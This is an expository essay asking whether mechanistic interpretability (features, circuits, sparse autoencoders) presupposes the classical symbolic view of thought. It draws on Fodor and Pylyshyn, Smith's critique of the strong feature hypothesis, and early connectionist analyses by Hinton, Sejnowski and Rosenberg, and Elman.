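# Does mechanistic interpretability presuppose classical symbolic structure in neural networks?

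## What are classical structure and mechanistic interpretability?

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain how a trained neural network turns inputs into outputs. Researchers look inside the network for components that each carry some meaning, and work out how those components combine. Classicism, an older position in cognitive science and the philosophy of mind, holds that thinking is computation over symbols. On this view, a thought has parts, the parts have their own meanings, and mental processes operate on the thought through its parts. Both approaches explain a complicated system through meaningful pieces that recur in many combinations. This similarity is why some people suspect that interpretability research relies on the classical picture, whether or not its researchers chose to adopt it.

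### The argument from productivity and systematicity

In the 1980s, researchers known as connectionists proposed networks of simple, densely linked units as models of the mind. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn gave classicism its clearest statement in their reply, *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), which argued that such a network could explain thought only by implementing a symbol system.

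They agreed with the connectionists that minds contain representations, and that a network's units, or groups of units, can have meanings. They disagreed about how meaningful states relate to one another. On their account, the only basic relation in a connectionist network is causal, with activity in one node raising or lowering activity in another. In a classical system, meaningful states can also be related as part to whole.

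Their illustration uses two machines that both infer "A" from "A and B". The connectionist machine has a node labelled "A&B" with a link to a node labelled "A", so exciting the first node excites the second. The classical machine writes expressions on a tape, and whenever an expression of the form "P&Q" appears there, it writes "P". On the tape, the symbol "A" is part of the symbol "A&B", but in the network, the node for "A" is not part of the node for "A&B". Only the node's label has parts, and swapping the labels would not change how the network runs.

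One reason to think that minds resemble the tape is productivity. A person who understands "Mary gave the test tube to John's daughter" can also understand the sentence about John's daughter's daughter, and so on without any obvious limit. A finite brain could do this if it had a finite stock of symbols and rules that can be applied to their own results. The connectionists David Rumelhart and James McClelland objected that people cope badly with sentences like "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn blamed limits of memory, and noted that people easily follow the nursery rhyme about the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat. But an unbounded capacity is an idealisation, and they did not want their case to rest on it.

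Systematicity needs no such idealisation. Any native speaker who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". A traveller with a phrase book might understand only one, because phrases can be memorised separately. We would expect the native speaker's two abilities to go together if both sentences, and both thoughts, consist of the same parts in different arrangements. If each thought were a single indivisible item, there would be no more reason to expect this than to expect someone who understands "rabbit" to understand "tree". Fodor and Pylyshyn extended the point to animals. They were prepared to bet that no creature could learn to pick the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle but be unable to learn the reverse, though they offered no experiments to support this.

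The argument is an inference to the best explanation, so it is weaker if thought is less systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn claimed, or if another explanation of systematicity is as good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* cites philosophers who think Fodor and Pylyshyn exaggerated how systematic people are. It also cites others who trace systematicity to evolution, since an animal that has to keep track of changing objects does better without arbitrary gaps in what it can think.

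### Three marks of a classical system

The argument also yields three conditions that a system must meet to count as classical, and these are more durable than the argument's conclusion. The sentence "John loves Mary" illustrates all three.

A classical representation contains its constituents. Philosophers say that a system tokens a representation when the representation actually occurs in it at a particular time. In 1990, Fodor and Brian McLaughlin stated that one expression is a classical constituent of another only if tokening the larger expression always involves tokening the smaller. A classical mind therefore cannot token JOHN LOVES MARY without also tokening JOHN, just as nobody can write out the sentence without writing the name. Fodor and Pylyshyn meant this physically, so that the parts of the symbol correspond to real parts or properties of the brain state.

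They distinguished this from a looser sense in which a concept has parts. Many connectionists treated the concept CUP as a pattern over "microfeatures" such as *has a handle*. Having a handle may be part of the definition of a cup, but that does not make the symbol for *has a handle* part of the symbol for CUP, just as the phrase "unmarried man" is not part of the word "bachelor".

A classical process must also apply to a representation because of its form. For example, a rule that turns anything of the form "x loves y" into "x loves someone" works on "John loves Mary", on "Mary loves John", and on sentences with new names of any length. A machine that contained well-formed symbols would fail this condition if its processing didn't depend on how they were arranged. The representations that the rule operates on must have structure, but the rule itself need not be written down in the system.

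The remaining mark is stable content, which means that a symbol keeps its meaning from one thought to another. JOHN has to mean John in both the thought that John loves Mary and the thought that Mary loves John. Otherwise, the shared symbol would not explain why a person who can think one can think the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn required only that a symbol contribute *approximately* the same meaning in every context, and they admitted that nobody knows how far natural languages meet even that standard. Idioms do not meet it, since knowing what "kicked" and "bucket" mean is little help in understanding "the man kicked the bucket".

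A representation that lacks the three marks shows how they work together. Suppose a network represents the thought that John loves Mary as a set of active features: *John-as-subject*, *loves* and *Mary-as-object*. *John-as-subject* and *John-as-object* are separate primitives that share only the spelling of their labels, so a network could easily have one without the other. The set also doesn't record who loves or hates whom when there are two clauses. "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" activates *John-as-subject*, *Bill-as-subject*, *Mary-as-object*, *Sally-as-object*, *loves* and *hates*, and so does "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary". Representing which item fills which role is now known as binding. One could add finer features, such as *lover-of-Mary*, but then the number of primitive features grows towards the number of sentences in the language.

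### The implementation dilemma

Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that connectionists face a dilemma. If a network has no constituent structure, it doesn't explain systematicity and is a poor theory of thought. If it has constituent structure and processes that respond to that structure, it is a classical machine implemented in a network, and it offers no alternative to classicism. They accepted that networks could serve as hardware. A VAX, a common computer of the time, manipulates symbols even though it too is a web of threshold elements through which excitation spreads.

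Classicists accept that a neural network can be systematic. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, one can build a network that can represent "John loves Mary" only if it can also represent "Mary loves John", but one can just as well build a network that can represent the first and not the second. The network framework therefore does not explain why all the minds we know are systematic, and classicists want a theory from which this follows as a law.

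The most relevant reply came from connectionists who accepted structured representations but rejected the label "implementation". In Paul Smolensky's tensor products, for instance, the parts of a representation are not literally present in the vector, but a calculation can recover them from it. Fodor and McLaughlin answered that absent parts cannot cause anything. Murat Aydede, in *Language of Thought* (1997), disagreed with both camps. He considered the physical presence of the parts an engineering detail and counted any system with combinatorial representations and structure-sensitive processes as classical, however these are realized.

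Philosophers disagree about the tokening condition. A network could behave completely systematically and still not be classical under Fodor and McLaughlin's strict rule, whereas Aydede's lenient rule might count most successful networks as classical. The strict rule is the better test here because it allows evidence about a network's internals to refute the claim that the network is classical.

Behaviour alone is often not enough to show whether a system has classical structure. Russin, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *From Frege to ChatGPT*, retell an example from the philosopher Gareth Evans about a tiny language with ten names and ten predicates, which make a hundred sentences. One speaker might know twenty meanings and a rule for combining them, another might know a hundred separate facts, and both would get every sentence right. Evans suggested teaching the speaker a new name in one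 sentence and seeing whether the speaker understands it in others. Looking inside the speaker would be more direct, which is hard with a person, but researchers can inspect every weight and activation in an artificial network.

### What goes on inside a transformer

The basic unit of a neural network is the neuron. It multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function. This function is often ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer feeds later ones. The list of numbers a layer produces for one input to the network is its activation vector. A list of three numbers specifies a point in ordinary space, or an arrow from the origin to that point, and a list of several thousand does the same in a space with several thousand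 dimensions.

Training sets a neural network's weights, and nobody assigns meanings to its neurons. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people specify how these models learn but not what they learn.

Modern language models are mostly transformers, a particular arrangement of layers. The model cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words (this "token" has nothing to do with the philosophers' "tokening"), and gives each one a starting vector. From then on every position in the text has its own running vector, the residual stream. Layers do not overwrite it. They read from it and add to it, and *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) writes the whole step in one line:

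$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}$$

Here $h_i^{l}$ is the vector for token $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^{l}$ is what attention adds, and $f_i^{l}$ is what the layer's feed-forward part adds.

Attention moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head selects which positions to read and what to copy from them. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches the word "Aunt" again. One kind of head, called an induction head, finds the token that followed "Aunt" the first time and copies "Sally" forward as a likely continuation. The feed-forward part of the layer, usually called the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), consists of ordinary neurons and processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into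 a score for every possible next token.

Each component of a transformer adds its output to a vector that holds the running total, so a researcher can ask what any one component contributed. Unlike a classical machine, a transformer isn't designed with separate slots in that vector for the subject and object of a sentence. If it keeps track of who loves whom, it learned to do so in training.

### Features, circuits and ablation

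*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes mechanistic interpretability as reverse engineering what a network has learned, in three steps. Researchers break the network into simpler components, form hypotheses about what each component does, and test those hypotheses. If a test fails, they revise the hypothesis or break the network up differently.

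Dividing a neural network into interpretable units has proved difficult. Neurons are the obvious candidates, and some are monosemantic, which means that they respond to one thing. Many, however, are polysemantic, which means that they respond to several unrelated things. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that is active for pictures of both cats and cars, so its activity alone does not show which one is in the picture. Attention heads and whole layers are no better as units.

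Most researchers therefore look for meaning in directions. Suppose that the more strongly a text concerns basketball, the further its vector moves along a certain line through activation space, and that this line doesn't align with any single neuron's axis. We call the property of being about basketball a feature, and the line its feature direction. To measure how strongly the feature is present, researchers multiply the vector and the direction entry by entry and add up the products. A space of a thousand dimensions has only a thousand directions at right angles to one another, but it has very many that are nearly at right angles. Networks seem to use these to store more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition.

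Bereska and Gavves define features as the fundamental units of a network's representations, which do not break down into simpler independent factors. They also call the concept elusive and allow that some features may not match any human concept. Earlier work supports that caution. A small transformer trained on modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) learned to add using a Fourier transform, whereas a person would carry digits, and researchers understood its method only after it had learned it.

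A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out one task. The induction head is part of one. It can find what came after "Aunt" only because a head in an earlier layer added information about the previous token to each position.

Researchers test a proposed circuit by intervening on its components. In an ablation, they remove a component's output, or replace it with something uninformative such as its average over many texts, and see what changes. If ablating the supposed induction head stops the model from predicting "Sally" but leaves its other predictions as accurate as before, the head probably matters for that task. In activation patching, a related technique, they replace the component's output with the one it produced on a different text. These experiments are good evidence of what a component causes but weaker evidence of what it represents, since a component can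 be indispensable to a task without representing what the researcher thinks it represents.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If features are directions, and there are more of them than dimensions, researchers need a way to find them. They usually train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second and much simpler network, on the activation vectors of the network they are studying. Cunningham and colleagues (2023) applied SAEs to small language models in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. By mid-2024, according to Barez and colleagues, researchers had applied them to models with billions of parameters.

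An SAE takes in a vector $\mathbf{x}$ and tries to give back the same vector. In between, it has to express $\mathbf{x}$ as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Each entry is a latent. The encoder computes how much of each latent to use:

$$\mathbf{f} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}})$$

The result $\mathbf{f}$ is the sparse code, a list with one number per latent, most of them zero. The decoder then multiplies each latent's own direction by its number and adds everything up:

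$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

Training adjusts the weights $W$ and the constants $\mathbf{b}$, over a great many vectors, so as to make this quantity (the loss) small:

$$L = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second grows with the total size of the entries in the code, and $\lambda$ sets its weight.

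In an invented example of the steps, the activation vector is (3, 4, 1) and the dictionary has four latents, one more than the vector has dimensions. All but one of the constants are zero.

| Latent | Encoder weights | Constant | Sum | Entry in the code | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −1, 0) | 0 | −1 | 0 | (1, 0, 0) |
| 2 | (−2, 1, 0) | 0 | −2 | 0 | (0, 1, 0) |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | (0, 0, 1) |
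| 4 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0 | 5 | 5 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) |

For latent 4, the encoder computes 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. Latents 1 and 2 are negative, so ReLU sets them to zero. The sparse code is (0, 0, 0.8, 5), which the decoder maps to 0.8 × (0, 0, 1) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (3, 4, 0.8). This differs from the original by 0.2 in the last coordinate, so the squared error is 0.04. With $\lambda$ = 0.1, the sparsity term is 0.1 × 5.8 = 0.58, and the loss is 0.62.

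The code (3, 4, 1, 0) also represents this vector. It uses the first three latents and reproduces (3, 4, 1) perfectly, but its sparsity term is 0.1 × 8 = 0.8, so the loss is lower for the slightly inaccurate code with two latents. An SAE trades accuracy for sparsity in this way throughout. Ideally, the loss would penalise the number of active latents, but a count changes in jumps and is awkward to train on, so the loss penalises the sum of their sizes instead. Another design, TopK, drops the sparsity term and keeps only the K largest entries.

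In practice, a dictionary usually has many times more latents than the vectors it describes have dimensions. After training, a researcher collects the texts on which a latent is most active, looks for what they have in common, and labels the latent accordingly. If latent 4 is high on passages about basketball and close to zero elsewhere, the researcher labels it "basketball". Researchers disagree about whether the latents are units the network itself uses or a convenient redescription, and the training loss does not settle this because it does not measure meaning.

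When the method works best, it turns an unreadable vector into a short list of items from a fixed vocabulary, and a circuit describes what the network does with them. A classicist would find this description familiar, which raises the question of whether searching for features and circuits amounts to searching for symbols. For "John loves Mary", the answer depends on whether the vector contains a representation of John as a part, whether later layers process that part according to its role, and whether the same part represents John in "Mary loves John".

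## What does mechanistic interpretability assume, and is that classicism?

Interpretability researchers make several assumptions about neural networks, some stronger than others. A researcher can accept the weaker ones and reject the stronger ones, so each has to be compared with classicism separately.

### Five assumptions

The most basic assumption is that a network has parts whose roles stay the same from one input to the next. The interpretability researcher Chris Olah defends it in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022) by comparing a trained network to a compiled computer program, which consists of machine instructions without the programmer's variable names. The weights correspond to the program, the activations to the computer's memory, and a neuron or feature direction to a variable, which is a place in memory that holds one quantity.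 A reader can't understand a line of code such as y = x + 5 without knowing what x and y stand for, so reverse engineers divide the memory into variables and work out what each one means from how the program uses it. Olah concludes that interpretability researchers must likewise divide activation vectors into pieces that people can understand independently. Otherwise they would have to study the network's behaviour over all its possible inputs, and there are far too many.

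Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, proposed that the fundamental units of neural networks are features, which correspond to directions. They based this on thousands of hours spent studying individual neurons, mainly in an image classifier called InceptionV1. For example, one family of neurons in InceptionV1 responds to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, and each neuron responds most strongly to a different orientation. The researchers called their claims speculative and compared them to three claims Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, one of which (that cells form much as crystals do) was badly wrong.

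The idea that features are directions is now called the linear representation hypothesis. The weak form is that many features are directions, and the strong form is that all of them are. Evidence for the weak form only slightly supports the strong form, because researchers who look for directions will mostly find the features that are directions.

Mechanistic interpretability also assumes that each direction has one meaning. Individual neurons often have several, like the one that responds to both cats and cars. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections that nobody can consider separately. Researchers hope that well-chosen directions avoid this problem, but linearity doesn't guarantee that they will, because a network could compute with directions that mean nothing to a person. It is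 also hard to say what counts as one meaning. Olah doesn't want to call every function of the input a feature, because "car or cat" would then be as good a feature as "car". Olah prefers to define features as whatever independent units a representation breaks down into, which assumes that such units exist.

Researchers also assume that features combine into circuits. InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars, and Olah and colleagues could see from its weights how it works. Features in the previous layer excite it when they detect windows in the upper part of its field of view and wheels in the lower part. Olah and colleagues conjectured that the same features and circuits turn up in many different networks, but they thought research on circuits could continue even if this were false.

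The most ambitious assumption is that a full catalogue of features and their connections would explain the whole network. Bereska and Gavves describe the field's aim as a complete specification of a network's computation, perhaps one as explicit as pseudocode, an informal outline of a program. Some researchers hoped to make AI systems safe by checking every feature in the catalogue. The catalogue could explain the whole network only if the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis is true and each direction has one meaning. It would have gaps if some of what the network computes has no direction, or has a direction that nobody can label.

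### The charge of hidden classicism

Lewis Smith, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind, criticised this last assumption in the essay *The "Strong" Feature Hypothesis Could Be Wrong* (2024). The argument has four premises:

1. If every variable in a network has its own direction, and every direction has one meaning, then a long enough list of directions and meanings describes the network completely.
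2. Interpretability researchers often work as if such a list existed, even if few of them would defend the idea when asked.
3. Such a list treats everything the network knows as something stored in it explicitly, which is also how the language of thought hypothesis and hand-coded AI treat knowledge.
4. A system can know things that it does not store explicitly.

If these are true, the list may be incomplete however long it gets, and researchers have repeated an old mistake without noticing.

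Smith's evidence for the second premise is that researchers label latents by the texts that activate them most, which assumes that a latent's meaning is some property of the input. Smith's counterexample is a loop counter. A program that repeats a step ten times has to keep count, and the count is a real variable with a simple job, but it matches nothing in the program's input or output. A researcher who examined it in isolation would probably call it uninterpretable. A network with counters would still have parts with stable roles, though, so the example challenges the usual way of labelling latents but not the search for variables.

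The comparison in the third premise is partly historical. Early AI researchers wrote facts and rules into their programs by hand, and Smith worries that interpretability researchers expect to find something similar inside a trained network. Anthropic had recently trained an SAE with 34 million latents, and Smith remarked that hand-coded AI did not fail for lack of 34 million if-statements. In a footnote, Smith compared the idea that each feature corresponds to one direction to the language of thought.

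The fourth premise comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who attacked the assumption that there is no computation without representation in *Styles of Mental Representation* (1983). A system represents something explicitly if some part of it stands for that thing, as a cell in a spreadsheet stands for a price. It represents something tacitly if it behaves appropriately without containing any such part. Smith illustrates this with chess. A player deciding on a move probably has some internal representation of the board, but must still find legal moves on that board. The player might look up a stored rule about knights, but would then need a way to apply it. If that always took another stored rule, the player would never move. At some point the system must simply be built to do the right thing.

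Smith's other chess example is AlphaZero, a program that combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Suppose it chooses one move over another because, after a very deep search, the positions that follow the first move have a higher expected value. The program must record the decision somewhere, but it may contain no representation of the reasons for it, unless the whole search counts as one.

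In a later review of the essay, Smith thought that it had been too cautious and that "the strong feature hypothesis is wrong" would have been a better title. Smith now considered the regress fatal to any version of the hypothesis that gives each direction one meaning. If a network understands a concept by activating a feature for it, one can ask how the feature understands the concept. Smith found the claim that directions are a network's main internal format, whatever they mean, more defensible, though still doubtful. Smith also reported that the strong view was once widespread but has lost much of its following, and that people still use SAEs to explore and debug models.

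### Tacit knowledge in classical systems

The regress argument works against the view that a system must store everything it knows. Classicists do not hold this view, since they accept that a classical machine can follow rules that are not written down in it. Fodor and Pylyshyn say that their dispute with connectionists is not about explicit rules.

AlphaZero is an awkward example for the charge because its search, which programmers wrote by hand, is its most classical part. The search applies the rules of chess to structured descriptions of positions. If AlphaZero's reasons are tacit, then a system with plenty of symbolic structure can have tacit reasons. Finding tacit knowledge in a network would therefore not show that the network isn't classical.

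A catalogue that lists only features would leave out any rule that a network follows without representing it. Suppose a network has a feature for a knight on b1, and its weights connect that feature to features for the squares a3, c3 and d2. These connections would embody part of the rule for how knights move, though no feature would represent the rule. A description of the circuit would include it. Smith suggests that circuits may be primary, with features as an occasional by-product. Researchers who study circuits can accept much of this, as long as the tacit part of the computation is compact enough for them to describe. If it consists of thousands of small heuristics, a circuit diagram might be accurate and still explain very little.

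### Atoms without syntax

The comparison with the language of thought conflates two views, atomism and classicism. Atomism is the view that a network's states break down into units that each have their own content. Classicism adds syntax, which arranges the units into complex representations. A reader with only a dictionary could not work out who loves whom in "John loves Mary", because that depends on how the words are arranged.

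The table sets the five assumptions beside the three marks of a classical system.

| Assumption | Do complex representations contain their parts? | Does processing respond to their form? | Does content stay stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network has parts with stable roles | Not required | Not required | Roles do, but a role need not be a meaning |
| Features are directions | Left open: a vector may be a sum of directions, but it is disputed whether the sum contains them | Not required | Not required |
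| Each direction has one meaning | Not required | Not required | Required |
| Features combine into circuits | Not required: the links are causal | Possible in some circuits | Usually taken for granted |
| A full catalogue explains the network | Not required | Not required | Required |

Mechanistic interpretability and classicism overlap most clearly in assuming that a representation's content is stable across contexts. Interpretability can be stricter about this, since Fodor and Pylyshyn ask only that a symbol make approximately the same contribution wherever it occurs. Smith gives a reason to doubt that latents meet even this weaker requirement. Some latents in small language models seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural in sentences with relative clauses, but many of them seemed to have a narrower meaning when judged by the texts that activated them most strongly. If a latent's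 meaning depends on the circuit that uses it, labels that ignore the circuit will be misleading, and a classicist who wanted to treat latents as symbols would have the same problem.

The car detector shows why a circuit need not have constituent structure. The wheel and window features excite the car feature, but they are not parts of it, just as the node for "A" is not part of the node for "A&B" in Fodor and Pylyshyn's connectionist machine. Fodor and Pylyshyn also warned against misreading network diagrams. A linguist can draw "John loves the girl" as a graph whose arrows show how the parts of the sentence are arranged. In a network diagram, including a circuit diagram, an arrow means only that one node sends activation to another.

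The layer below the car detector is a harder case. Its activity as a whole is something like a picture, with windows in one place and wheels in another, and the car detector responds to their arrangement. This is a limited sensitivity to structure. But the detector's weights fit a single template, whereas the rule that takes "P&Q" to "P" applies to expressions of any complexity, including ones the machine has never processed.

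Some of the appearance of classicism comes from labels. People explain networks in sentences, so their explanations have syntax whether or not the networks do. For example, the label "John is the subject of the sentence" has grammatical parts, but the latent it describes may be as indivisible as the primitive feature *John-as-subject*.

Another of Smith's objections is evidence against hidden classicism. Imagine a network that represents coloured shapes with three features for colour (red, blue and green) and three for shape (circle, triangle and square). An SAE with enough latents might learn nine entries, one for each combination, instead of the six that the network uses. Each entry would have one clear meaning, but the catalogue would not show that the network builds "red circle" out of "red" and "circle". Smith's complaint that catalogues can miss combinatorial structure is close to the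 one Fodor and Pylyshyn made about connectionist models, and it would be odd to make it about a method that was covertly classical. Even the six-entry catalogue would leave binding unexplained, since a red circle beside a blue square activates the same four features as a blue circle beside a red square.

A network can therefore have readable features without classical structure. It can also have classical structure without readable features. *Connectionist Languages of Thought*, a philosophical paper on whether networks can have symbols, notes that the parts of a complex symbol may be spread out in space, like the words of a written sentence, or in time, like those of a spoken one. A network that tokened JOHN, LOVES and MARY one after another could have classical constituents even though no single activation vector contained all three. Similarly, a word processor can store the name "John"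 at almost any memory address, so if we treated the contents of its memory as one long vector, no fixed direction would correspond to the name. The parts of a classical symbol have to be physically real, but adding vectors is only one way of combining them. Evidence that features are not directions would therefore be a problem for SAEs but not for classicism.

Olah's analogy with compiled programs may be the best support for the charge, since those programs run on uncontroversially classical machines, but it relies on very little of what makes the machines classical. Olah asks researchers to find variables, and a program can have variables without having complex symbols. A thermostat's program, for example, can store the current and target temperatures as two variables with stable meanings, compare them, and switch on the heating. The analogy also allows researchers to look for the equivalent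 of lists, trees or sentences in a network's memory, which would be a classical project, but it doesn't require them to.

### Decomposition in biology

Explaining a system by taking it apart is much older than the language of thought hypothesis, and biologists do it routinely. Olah and colleagues described the study of circuits as a kind of cellular biology of deep learning, and they took the term "motif", for a pattern that recurs in many circuits, from systems biology.

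The philosophers of science William Bechtel and Robert Richardson, in *Discovering Complexity* (1993), described how biologists divide a system's activity into simpler operations and then look for the parts that perform them. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) that interpretability researchers seek explanations of this kind. In their sense, a mechanism is a set of entities and activities organised so that they produce some phenomenon. A physiologist can explain circulation by describing how the heart, its valves and the blood vessels together move blood around the body, without supposing that the body contains a language.

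This accounts well for the assumption that networks have parts with stable roles and for the practice of testing parts by ablation, but it doesn't account for features. A heart valve has a function but doesn't represent anything, whereas a feature direction is supposed to carry information about something, such as basketball or wheels. As Williams and colleagues put it, researchers treat networks as a special kind of mechanism whose basic components are representations. This additional commitment does come from the study of minds, but connectionists shared it with classicists.

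Williams and colleagues also separate a representation's content, which is what it represents, from its vehicle, the internal state that does the representing. One research question they list is how vehicles for objects and properties combine into vehicles for facts. Classicists answer that the vehicle for a fact contains the vehicles for the object and the property. An interpretability researcher can hold all five assumptions without having a view on this question.

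The biological reading casts doubt on the idea of a complete catalogue. Sharkey and colleagues write of "carving neural networks at their joints", which suggests that each network has one correct set of parts. Williams and colleagues object that biological systems rarely have one. A neuron's firing can be a single step in an explanation of behaviour, and it can also be explained by the opening and closing of ion channels. Neither level is more real. The best way to divide a network would then depend on whether the researcher wants to control its outputs, understand how it generalises or detect deception. A classicist can accept many levels, but will insist that only the level of representations matters for the dispute, and that the structure found there must cause the behaviour.

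Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, accept that the right amount of detail depends on the researcher's purpose. But they think there is also a fact to discover, because a network that generalises well already contains an explanation of its behaviour in the steps it takes from input to output. On their account, a researcher's explanation is faithful if its intermediate steps, and not only its outputs, match the network's. They make no general commitment to how networks represent features, and treat the linear view underlying SAEs as one particular theory.

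Ayonrinde and Jaburi think interpretability depends on a conjecture they call explanatory optimism. In its strong version, humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of a suitable class of intelligent systems, and in its weak version, they can understand most of it. The conjecture would be false if a network relied on many alien concepts, which no amount of effort or translation could make intelligible to people. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no argument that the conjecture is true, but ask others to formalise and prove it. They say that if even the weak version is false, the field may be unable to explain networks to humans at all.

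Explanatory optimism is also independent of classicism. Without appealing to symbols with constituent structure, researchers could explain how the small transformer did modular addition. And they might be unable to explain a classical system if it had billions of rules operating on symbols for alien concepts.

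## What did researchers find inside the networks of the 1980s and 1990s?

Connectionists were already looking inside their own networks when Fodor and Pylyshyn published their critique. They searched for units with readable meanings, sorted activation vectors into categories and traced which units drove the output, much as interpretability researchers do now. They found many readable features but little that resembled a sentence with parts. Many of them used these methods while seeking an alternative to classicism, which is some reason to doubt that the methods presuppose symbols.

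### Units that people could read

Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, trained a network on two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian, with twelve people in each. Given "Colin" and "has-aunt", for example, the network had to name Colin's two aunts. Each of the 24 people and 12 relationships had its own input unit, so the input didn't show which people were similar. The units for people fed into one group of six hidden units, and the units for relationships fed into another six. After these came layers of 12 and 6 units, then an output unit for each person. Hinton trained the network on 100 of the 104 facts in the trees and tested it on the other four. The network got all four right in one run and three in another.

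Hinton then drew the 24 weights leading into each of the six person units. One unit separated the English from the Italians, another coded a person's generation, and another coded the branch of the family, although the inputs didn't include any of this information. No unit coded a person's sex, probably because the relationship already settles the sex of the answer (an aunt is a woman). To make the weights easier to read, Hinton shrank each one by 0.2% after every update, so only the useful ones stayed large. The sparsity term in an SAE has a similar purpose, but it shapes a second network rather than the network under study, as Hinton's shrinking did.

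These features are like the microfeatures that Fodor and Pylyshyn distinguished from real constituents, and Hinton saw the problem with them two years before they did. The network used different units for a person in the question and a person in the answer, so although its features were readable, it had no single representation of Colin that could be used in both roles. Hinton admitted that with such role-specific codes it is unclear how a system could identify the John in "John hit Mary" as the John in "Mary divorced John". He proposed giving each concept a standard code and adding a mechanism to translate it into the role-specific codes, but he did not implement this proposal in the network.

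A network trained on logic looked more classical. *Density Plots of Hidden Value Unit Activations Reveal Interpretable Bands* (1995), by Istvan Berkeley, Michael Dawson and colleagues, describes a network with 14 input units, 10 hidden units and 3 output units that classified arguments by type and validity. For each hidden unit, the researchers plotted its activation on each of the 576 arguments as a dot. The dots often fell into separate bands, and the arguments within a band shared a feature, such as the connective in the first premise.

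In 1997, Dawson, David Medler and Berkeley concluded that the inside of a connectionist network can look very classical, and that an interpretation of it can still be a new theory of how to do the task, not just an implementation of an existing one. This directly answered the implementation dilemma. But a band that indicates the connective "or" shows that the network detected a property of an argument, and the band need not be part of a larger representation of that argument. The arguments also had a fixed format, so the experiment could not show whether the network's rules would apply to longer expressions. Berkeley and colleagues used hidden units that respond only to a narrow range of total input, which may have made bands more likely.

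The bands also don't fit well with the idea that features are directions. If a unit's meaning depends on its level of activation, so that it means one thing at 0.2 and another at 0.8, a researcher who looked only at the inputs that activate it most would miss the lower band.

### Categories in the hidden layer

Other networks had few readable units. Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987) described NETtalk in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*. The network read seven letters at a time and produced the sound of the middle one. It had 203 input units, 80 hidden units and 26 output units, and the version they analysed got 95% of sounds right on a list of 1,000 common words. One hidden unit responded only to vowels, but most took part in several regularities of English spelling, and today's researchers would call those units polysemantic.

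Sejnowski and Rosenberg therefore examined the whole hidden layer. For each of 79 pairings of a letter with a sound, such as "c" pronounced as "k", they averaged the activation vectors. They then applied hierarchical cluster analysis, which joins the most similar vectors into groups, then the most similar groups into larger ones, until they form a single tree. The tree's main division separated all the vowels from all the consonants. When they trained three networks from different random starting weights, the final weights were completely different but the trees were nearly the same. Olah and colleagues later conjectured that the same features recur in different networks. NETtalk is an early precedent, but only for categories, because Sejnowski and Rosenberg could not match individual units across networks.

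The finer branches of such a tree can depend on how the researcher sets up the analysis. In Sejnowski and Rosenberg's tree, the vowels divided further by letter and the consonants mostly by sound. Rosenberg (1987), in *Revealing the Structure of NETtalk's Internal Representations*, analysed another version of NETtalk and found nearly the reverse, with vowels arranged by the position and height of the speaker's tongue and consonants by the letters that usually spell them. This version had a different output code, and Rosenberg averaged the vectors by sound instead of by letter and sound, so the two trees are not directly comparable.

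Rosenberg had some independent support for the vowel categories, because the network tended to confuse vowels that were close to each other in the tree. But Rosenberg also found that English spelling largely reflects these tongue positions, so the network could have picked up the pattern from the spellings without representing a tongue at all.

Elman (1990) applied cluster analysis to a network that predicted the next word in a sentence. At each step, the network received a word and a copy of its previous hidden activations, which served as its memory. It had 150 hidden units and a vocabulary of 29 words, and Elman trained it on 10,000 sentences of two or three words, such as "woman smash plate". Every word had its own input unit, so nothing in the input marked a word as a noun or a verb. Yet when Elman averaged the hidden vectors for each word and clustered them, nouns separated from verbs,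 animate nouns from inanimate ones, and verbs that need an object from verbs that cannot take one.

The researcher Tony Plate warned Elman that averaging might have produced these clusters. The hidden vector for a word depends partly on the words before it, and nouns and verbs follow different words, so the average vectors for nouns and verbs could differ even in an untrained network. Elman responded by clustering all of the more than 27,000 individual vectors, and no occurrence of any word appeared on another word's branch. This addressed the concern about averaging, but analysing an untrained network would have been a more direct test of whether learning had produced the categories.

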